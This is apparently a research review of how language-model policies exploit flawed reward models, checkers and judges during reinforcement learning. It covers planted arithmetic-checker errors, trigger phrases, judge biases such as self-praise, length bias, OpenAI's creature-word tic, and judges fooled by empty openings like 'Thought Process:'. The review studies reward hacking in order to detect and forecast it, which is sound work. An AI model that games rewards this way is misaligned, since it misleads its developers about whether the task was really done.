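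The reward models' tendency to agree with the user was hard to correct. On one set of tasks, the correction reduced a Skywork model's preference for wrong suggestions (harmful agreement) from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model otherwise got wrong, its preference for correct suggestions (helpful agreement) also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In another model, on mathematics questions, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% while helpful agreement fell sharply. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the reward models' activations to tell helpful from harmful agreement, but in most models the classifiers did little better than chance. A direction for "agrees with the user" therefore seems to carry little information about whether the user is right, so removing it reduces both kinds of agreement.

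The evidence about style is weaker. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses that resembled the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This shows only that style predicts the score. Fein and colleagues call it contamination, but responses typical of that model may have been better. They also class style as resistant to linear correction, yet after they removed one direction, a linear classifier could barely detect style, much as with length.

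They also checked whether the corrections reduced the reward models' accuracy more generally. Removing the directions for length, hedging, stated confidence and answer order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, with nearly all of the gain in the older model.

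The best-of-64 tests also showed that a developer can get different results by measuring length bias across all prompts or among answers to the same prompt. An earlier correction, which adjusts scores for length across all prompts, cut the overall correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average absolute correlation was 0.12, slightly above the 0.10 without any correction. Fein and colleagues' method reduced this same-prompt correlation to about 0.04.

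### Neurons and dictionary features

Other methods work with smaller parts of the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with five countable features, such as length and exclamation marks, then fixed those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. The effect on the reward models was small. When the better response was the shorter one, FsfairX chose correctly 78.0% of the time, compared with 77.9% before and 85.1% with a simple length penalty. A neuron can track length without much influence on the score, or other neurons can carry the same information.

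Sun and colleagues instead used their pairs with and without Markdown to search for dictionary features. For each feature, they divided its average increase under Markdown by a measure of how much that increase varied, then switched off the ten features with the highest ratios. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on test items where the worse response had the more attractive formatting.

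Their dictionaries came from the language model the reward models were built on, and reconstructed the reward models' activations well only up to layer 9. In later layers the reconstruction errors grew by orders of magnitude, so the search covered only the early layers. That was enough to find formatting, which appeared mostly in layers 1 to 3, but the search would miss a bias that arises later. Even in the early layers, replacing activations with their reconstructions shifted the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points without removing any features.

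*BiasReducer* (2026) trains an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder to learn which attributes influence a reward model. It re-ranks these attributes for each new dataset, so a bias that matters for chat can rank low for mathematics. The method raised scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, averaged across five reward models.

Most of these internal methods start from a known attribute and find where the reward model represents it. A developer could instead list the dictionary features that affect the score most and read the text that activates them. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* tried this with six dictionaries trained on a 7-billion-parameter preference model. In the discussion under the post, its author doubted that the method could find spurious features across a large dataset on its own, because it had not found all the features that affected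 the reward.

### What an empty search leaves open

The methods differ in which errors they could detect at all:

| Method | What it can express | True labels it needs | Does it establish cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired edits | Any attribute that someone names and can edit | None, if the edit leaves quality unchanged | Yes, for everything the edit changed |
| Explanations tested by edits | Any behaviour a language model can describe and edit | Human choices, to find pairs where the reward model erred | Partly, since small changes count and edits can affect quality |
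| Patterns in code | Surface patterns that a line of code can check | One for each example | Only with the added editing step |
| Linear directions | A known attribute that lies along one or a few directions | None to find the direction, but some to check the correction | Yes, for the effect of the direction on the score |
| Neurons | Countable features that individual neurons track | None to find them, but some to decide how many to edit | Only when someone edits the neurons |
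| Dictionary features | Concepts in the dictionary, at layers it reconstructs well | None to find them | Only when someone switches them off |

If a search finds nothing, the developer learns only that none of the patterns tried passed the test on the available data. For example, 95 candidate patterns failed for precise instruction following. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that there may have been no surface pattern, or one that their code could not express. Whether a response obeys an instruction depends on how the two relate, which is hard to capture in a single line of code that works for every instruction. The language model may also have failed to suggest the right pattern, or the pattern may have been too rare to reach statistical significance.

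An empty result is more reassuring if the search usually finds patterns that exist. Ravuru and Srivastava provide a rough check of this, using online comments in which people had labelled mentions of eight identity groups. Without using those labels, the search found patterns containing words for six of the groups but missed "male" and "female". It kept only ten patterns, which may explain the omissions.

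Suppose a search detects a real pattern 75% of the time and never reports a false one. If the developer starts with a 50% chance that a serious pattern exists, an empty result lowers that chance to 0.125/(0.125 + 0.5), or 20%. If the search detects only 20% of real patterns, an empty result lowers it to 44%. A developer can estimate the detection rate by planting known errors in a reward model and counting how many the search finds, though the estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to describe than the natural ones.

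## Experiments with planted errors: which ones training exploits

Researchers can plant known errors in a proxy to see how many of them a search finds. They can also see which ones training exploits, because they know exactly when the proxy is wrong and can compare every response with the truth.

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a program that marks arithmetic. They trained two open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these sums perfectly, so the only marking errors were the ones they planted. Each run lasted 500 steps, and each step used 64 new questions with four responses to each. Afterwards they measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, on another 500 questions.

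| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails correct answers that don't contain one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
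| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although in some cases OLMo had still not caught up by step 500. When a particular feature of an answer triggers a false negative, a model can learn to avoid that feature. In an extreme test, the checker failed every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that fooled the language detector, and both then learned the arithmetic. A model can't avoid the error this way if the checker fails every answer on some topic, because no answer on that topic can earn a reward.

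Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every response passed by about step 50. The training algorithm learns by comparing four responses to the same question, so it learns nothing when all four pass, and accuracy stopped improving. The "Certainly" error had the same effect, whereas the "python" error destroyed nearly all the ability the models had started with. These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

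The plateaus reflect less improvement than they seem to. Before any training, Qwen already gets 53.3% of the sums right with less random sampling, so the "Certainly" run added only about 11 points to that.

A very simple auditor could have predicted all of these systematic errors, yet their effects ranged from almost nothing to collapse. Another rule, which passed wrong answers within a set length range, was just as predictable. In most settings, the checker passed fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, and learning was only somewhat slower. The policy apparently could not easily control the length of its answers. It was better at hitting the range when the range was near 300, the length at which answers settled under a perfect checker.

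### Conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because responses that open with "Certainly!" tend to continue with ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, while responses that mention Python tend to contain a short program followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one trained model wrote such a program and reported −33.054.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. A response's true advantage is its true reward minus the average true reward for the same question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

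Suppose 20% of a model's responses to each question are correct. The standard deviation is 0.4, so a correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and a wrong one has (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. If responses with "Certainly" are correct 32% of the time and responses with "python" 14% of the time, then

C("Certainly") = 0.32 × 2 − 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.30

C("python") = 0.14 × 2 − 0.86 × 0.5 = −0.15

Rewarding "Certainly" favours a habit that goes with better answers than average, while rewarding "python" favours one that goes with worse answers.

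To test this idea, they collected 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo and looked for three-token phrases that occurred in 5–15% of them. They then used about 60 of these phrases as triggers, with one training run of up to 300 steps for each. Four examples show the range of results:

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model learned to do |
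|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Use the phrase at each addition, with correct working |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Fit the phrase into correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solve the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeat the prompt instead of answering |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau even when fairly rare, because they spread along with correct working. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse when common and tended to die out when rare.

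Frequency may matter so much in the last two rows because the trigger's advantage shrinks as the model learns the task. A response with the trigger always gets a reward of 1. Ordinary responses average 0.2 when 20% of them are correct, which gives the trigger a lead of 0.8, but that lead falls to 0.1 once 90% are correct. A trigger that goes with bad answers therefore has to spread before the model learns to answer correctly without it. At the start, "reason step by" appears in about 42% of groups of four responses and "let me verify" in about 22%, so training has roughly twice as many chances to reinforce the first.

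Gupta and Joshi summarize these results differently, writing that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times starting frequency. The examples don't fit a simple product. The product is only twice as large for "reason step by" as for "let me verify", but the model lost nearly all its accuracy with the first phrase and almost none with the second. Frequency seems to work more like a threshold, though four illustrative runs aren't enough to establish where it lies.

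The collapse is also more severe than the exponential tilt predicts. A checker whose only errors are false positives passes every correct answer, so the tilt multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and falsely passed wrong answers by the same factor. Suppose each trigger in the worked example initially appears in 10% of responses. Under strong pressure, the tilt would raise accuracy from 20% to about 75% with "Certainly" and 70% with "python". In the experiment, accuracy fell to about 1% with "python".

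This is probably because the formula treats each response separately, whereas a neural network generalizes. An update that makes a Python-style response to one question more likely also does so for other questions. Correct arithmetic is harder to learn and has to be right for each new question, so the Python style can spread much faster than correct answers.

### One-sided tolerances and unreliable triggers

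Egashira and colleagues also compared a checker that accepted answers on both sides of the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted a range half as wide and made fewer errors at the start, but it did more harm, especially to OLMo.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and a model's answers vary by up to 4 in either direction around a central value. A checker that accepts anything from 90 to 110 will pass all the answers if they centre on 100. A checker that accepts only 100 to 110 will fail about half of them, but will pass them all if they centre on 105. The wider range allows careless answers, but the narrower one rewards a consistent overestimate, so an auditor that predicts the direction of the error would be more useful here than one that estimates how often errors occur.

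Triggers that work only some of the time are less dangerous. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as fast as with a perfect checker. At 80%, the collapse was no longer complete, and Qwen's accuracy began to fall but recovered after about step 100. A wrong response with an 80% trigger earns 0.8 on average, so ordinary responses can earn more once they are correct over 80% of the time, though they can never earn more than a response with a trigger that always works. For "Certainly" and for the tolerance, lower reliability reduced the damage, but the paper doesn't report that exploitation stopped.

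Errors can also interact. When the checker rejected English answers and accepted other responses that contained "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly". The errors only delayed Qwen's learning, but OLMo collapsed completely.

### Occasional access to a perfect checker

A perfect checker may be impractical to use throughout training but feasible to use occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the flawed checker and the perfect one to see how often the perfect one was needed. For errors that had caused a plateau, using it once every 10 steps mostly restored learning, though more slowly than usual. For "python", the same schedule only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect checker every second step.

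In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed checker then passed everything, which gave no learning signal, so the models learned almost entirely from the perfect checks. So a developer who sees accuracy recover can't conclude that the model has stopped exploiting the flaw. If the perfect checks ended, nothing would reward the model for staying correct.

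### When random errors lower the final result

The studies of random errors reached more optimistic conclusions. Rad and colleagues, who found that the sign of J decides whether a model learns, also predicted how fast it learns:

learning speed ∝ J/σ

J, also known as Youden's index, is again 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards for a question. With σ held fixed, training with a checker that has J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

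They tested this on Python programming problems, where the untrained model solved 12.8%. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with a perfect checker, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and only 0.2% with J = −0.1. At J = 0.3, accuracy also depended on the kind of error, reaching 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs and 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong ones.

The formula can explain this gap. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is about 0.19 for the checker with false negatives and 0.44 for the checker with false positives, so the model should initially learn more than twice as fast with false negatives. The prediction reverses when accuracy is high. That may be why false negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives did in the arithmetic experiment, although Qwen showed a small difference the other way.

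This also helps explain why flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, by only about four points. J was only 0.2, so learning should have been about five times slower. But the model started at 4.82% and apparently trained for long enough to make most of the improvement it would have made with correct rewards.

In that study, each flip applied to every response to a question. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) explains why this kind of noise is fairly mild. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantages are 1 − 2p times their true values, so they keep the correct sign as long as p is below one half. Flipping verdicts independently can scramble the ranking within a group.

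Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs. When they flipped up to 20% of groups, its average reward stayed within one percentage point of the error-free run, and at 30% it stayed within about two points. Flipping 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% the confidence interval included a loss of up to 2.9 points. The flips were also redrawn each time a question came up, so these experiments provide little evidence about a verifier that consistently makes the same errors.

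Random errors can lower the final result in several circumstances:

- **Training stops early.** OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the arithmetic checker failed half of its correct answers.
- **A penalty holds the policy near its starting point.** Rad and colleagues agree with El Mansouri and colleagues that noise then lowers the accuracy at which training settles, so more training can't close the gap.
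- **The model copes badly with noise.** Llama-3.1-8B was the model that collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped.
- **The training algorithm lacks a safeguard.** El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points without clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Biases planted in language-model judges

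Unlike arithmetic, many tasks depend on a judge's opinion. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a language model that scored responses against written criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B on one set of instruction-following tasks and one of medical questions. Each response received the judge's normal score, plus 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature. They used the normal score as a stand-in for the response's true quality.

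Six of the eight planted biases led to reward hacking. The researchers dated its start to the point where the total score had diverged from the normal score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | A specific format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
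| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Phrases of blessing | Not given | None |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medical | A specific format | Not given | None |

The odds ratio serves much the same purpose as conditional advantage. It divides the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses. In both tasks, the features with higher ratios began to spread sooner. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, where correct working helped some triggers spread.

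The evidence for this pattern comes from six runs of one small model. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps of training, which ended only eight steps before the earliest onset. The ratios are therefore closer to an early warning during training than to a forecast before it. The researchers suspect that the other two biases went unexploited because the features were rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have changed this.

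How fast a feature spread after its onset depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66%. The format also spread unusually slowly in training. A larger bonus made a feature's onset earlier but made almost no difference to how fast the feature then spread.

The biases that training exploited late still hurt performance. On a medical benchmark, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, while the one that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. Self-praise also did the most damage on the instruction-following benchmark. A low odds ratio can delay exploitation but make it more harmful once it happens, because the model is learning a habit associated with failure.

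### Wrong answers taken from the model itself

Errors can also enter through the answer key. If a key contains a mistake that the model often makes, the verifier rewards the model for repeating it. Anyone who knows the model's common mistakes can predict such an error, but it has no trigger that works across questions.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built a key like this from the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They started with a dataset from an earlier study that had reported that training on entirely wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. They found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right, because the original key had omitted valid answers or the checker had failed to recognize equivalent ones. They removed these answers and trained the same model on mixtures of correct and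 wrong keys.

Average accuracy across five benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. But the average training reward was 149% higher with all-wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought the model was learning unusually well.

But there was no collapse like the one "python" caused. A model that learns to repeat one mistake earns a reward on that question but gains no shortcut for the next. A model trained entirely on wrong answer keys did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Using random integers as keys did much more damage, lowering accuracy below that of the untrained model.

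A correction designed for random errors did not recover the lost accuracy, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rate. The correction assumes that errors are independent of the question, but these errors depended on it.

Other models respond differently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes replacing correct answer keys with the model's most common wrong answer out of 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were corrupted, while Llama models earned high rewards but generalized worse. Some of the replacement keys may have been correct, since an automatic verifier decided which answers were wrong. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes these differences to how well a model already handles that kind of task. A capable model can benefit from almost any training that makes its existing skills more consistent.

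### What 58 studies have in common

In *Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, Gupta and Joshi sort the evidence by type of error. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors the policy can trigger can cause a plateau or collapse, while those it can't trigger erode accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. They put the wrong answer keys in this last group and the planted judge biases among the errors a policy can exploit if it discovers them.

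This resolves much of the apparent conflict between studies. Plesner and colleagues studied random flips and found that an imperfect verifier can be good enough, while Zhu and Kang studied mistakes that the model was already inclined to make and found that noisy data is destructive.

The studies share some weaknesses. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single run or one pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi took their distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, whose experiment is still the only controlled comparison of its kind.

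Experiments that train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and test it on MATH-500 can make a bad reward look harmless. In one study, random rewards raised the model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The test problems may have been in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped.

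### Forecasting exploitation before training

The experiments with planted errors suggest two measurements for judging whether training will exploit a predictable error: how often the starting model produces the trigger, and whether the responses that contain it are better or worse than average. The error rate alone isn't enough, as the one-sided tolerance showed.

The most direct test of starting frequency comes from *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI training. Llama 3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each training run secretly rewarded a different word.

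| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Ranking the words by frequency gave the right order, but it did not show that any word was safe. Training made "Tuesday" common even though the word has little to do with ancient forests. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect.

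The exact times are harder to predict for rare words. Prime Intellect reports that above a starting frequency of 1%, each doubling saves about three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. But in the table, "Tuesday" started at half the frequency of "Copper" and took more than twice as long, which suggests the relationship doesn't flatten. One reason may be that the lowest frequencies are very uncertain, since they match one, two and three stories out of 640. If that was the sample size, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

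How quickly the secret word spreads also depends on the task. In another set of runs, the model wrote short texts that had to follow certain rules, and the secret word was "silver". The word reached half of the responses after 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at the rules, but after only 38 when it had to satisfy every rule at once and almost never succeeded. It also spread fairly quickly when the rules were so easy that the model had nothing left to learn. In both of the faster cases, the bonus had less competition from the real task. Banning the letter "v" made the rules harder to follow and sped up the spread of "silver", even though the ban should have discouraged the word.

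So a forecast needs at least the trigger's frequency, its conditional advantage and some measure of how much the model can still gain by doing the task properly. The experiments with planted biases add a fourth factor, which is how easily the model can produce the trigger on purpose. Egashira and colleagues came closest to a forecast, since they measured the trigger's frequency and conditional advantage on the untrained model and then ran the training. But they used these measurements to explain the outcomes, and did not fit a rule on some triggers and test it on others.

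Even with a good rule, a developer would need to see the trigger first. A trigger that occurs in 0.1% of responses has a 37% chance of not appearing in an audit of 1,000. Over 500 training steps with 256 responses each, it would appear about 128 times even if it never became more common, and training could reinforce it each time.

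## Reward models and judges exploited in training

In ordinary training, where nobody has planted the errors, a score can rise because the responses are improving or because the policy has found a flaw in the proxy. The score alone doesn't show which, so a second measure closer to the true objective is needed. Human judgement is the obvious choice, but collecting it at every stage of dozens of training runs costs too much.

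### Overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels.

They plotted the gain in gold score, R, against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. A different formula fitted each method:

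best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α represents how much optimization helps and β how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its initial value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its initial value at about 2.7 times that distance.

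The divergence under best-of-n equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. It falls to zero at d = 5, or about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther than best-of-n did for the same change in scores, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

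The curves measure the total effect of a proxy's errors but don't identify any pattern in them. Gao and colleagues suspect that the later decline comes mostly from unusual responses, where a rule the proxy learned from ordinary responses no longer holds. For example, in other experiments they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Later work confirmed the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these policies' win rates as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better supported than the exact formula. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but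 correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, a policy can gain at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true reward and p the share of compared responses that are relevant to a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data sets the limit, and further optimization can only exploit the proxy's errors. The limit rises very slowly with M. With p = 1, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take trillions of comparisons.

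The tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold score, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. The tests covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but not policy training.

All of these experiments assume that the gold model stays reliable, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it did not. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write responses that also fooled the gold judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

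### How much of the gain was length

Researchers had noticed for years that models write longer answers after training on human feedback, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the extra length mainly to the reward models. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and automatically generated preferences about conversations.

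To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, they grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group could not come from longer responses. They also trained policies with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length.

| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins against the starting model: learned reward, length-only reward |
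|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100, 230 | 2% | 58%, 56% |
| Technical answers | 203, 257 | 53% | 58%, 59% |
| Conversations | 59, 94 | 27% | 63%, 64% |

The language model that judged the comparisons may have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than training on the length-only reward did, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description instead.

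A developer could have measured the correlation between length and reward before training any policy. It was 0.72 for general questions, 0.67 for conversations and 0.55 for technical answers, and the three settings ranked the same way by length's share of the eventual reward gain. But three settings are a small sample, and the technical answers started close to the maximum length, which left them less room to grow. Longer answers can also be more informative, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain was error.

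### OpenAI's creature words

One of OpenAI's rewards favoured words for creatures, a less obvious feature to check than length. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced these words to the reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its writing for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

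The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by the personality users selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was nearly 80 times as frequent with that personality as in all other responses.

This did not settle the cause, because the instructions alone might have encouraged whimsical metaphors. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses from reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the rewards of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of those that did not.

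Keeping the task fixed matters because a request for a fantasy story leads to more mentions of goblins than a question about taxes, and the two may also earn different rewards for unrelated reasons. With the task fixed, comparing the reward signals shows which of them favours creature words. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

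OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour, and chance alone would put 16 or more of 21 in favour about 1.3% of the time. The comparison also doesn't show whether the words themselves earned the reward, because responses with goblins may have been more playful throughout, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing only the creature words and scoring the responses again would have answered this.

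The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in responses with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. The habit also spread through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many responses containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

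In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex.

A few mentions of goblins do little harm, but the case shows that a very simple pattern can escape notice. A word count on responses already available during training could have detected it, but OpenAI checked for it only after people had seen the result. Listing the words that high-scoring responses use more often than low-scoring responses to the same task might have revealed the pattern without anyone knowing to look for goblins.

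### Judges that accept empty answers

Other flaws stop a model from doing its task at all. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the policy learned to write only a short opening, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge was a language model that compared answers with a reference solution, which should make cheating hard. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs ended up as "Thought Process:".

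Anyone could have found this flaw beforehand by submitting such an opening to the judge, but a test using only ordinary attempts at the problems would not have revealed it. In direct tests, single symbols and stock openings fooled this judge, Qwen2.5-72B, 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

Whether training exploits a flaw can also depend on chance. In Li, Wu and Liu's experiment with the judge that accepted empty responses, five of the ten runs collapsed, most within about 170 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. At that rate, a developer would have a one in two chance of seeing no collapse in a single run, and a one in eight chance of seeing none in three runs.

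A more accurate judge is not always safer either. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from an earlier experiment with a small open model and a version of it fine-tuned to verify answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate, yet training exploited it and not the original. Their explanation is that training can reinforce a false pass only if the policy produces the response and the judge accepts it. They call the product of three numbers a pattern's exposure:

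exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Lyu and colleagues measured how often seven judges accepted 14 known patterns, including a lone "{". The more accurate judge accepted that symbol on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on 13%. When they trained the same starting policies against each judge on hard problems, the policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one.

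The judges' flaws occurred naturally, but the 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce each pattern at a chosen rate. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of their 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. They also recorded predictions beforehand for six further runs with two patterns each, and all six predictions were correct.

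This is the closest anyone has come to a tested forecast, but it requires a list of patterns to measure and predicts only which one will be exploited first. Once that pattern fills most of the outputs, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it. Exposure also doesn't measure how much advantage each false pass receives. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few responses pass, so a false pass scores well above its group's average. An accepted response to a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage of one to an easy problem.

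Gupta and Joshi describe training a model on medical questions, with a judge awarding points for meeting written criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly awarded points that were undeserved grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, this share did not grow, but other models, comparing responses without the criteria, rated the untrained model's better on 78.4% of prompts. The criteria had left out something important, and checking how accurately the judge applied them would not reveal the omission.

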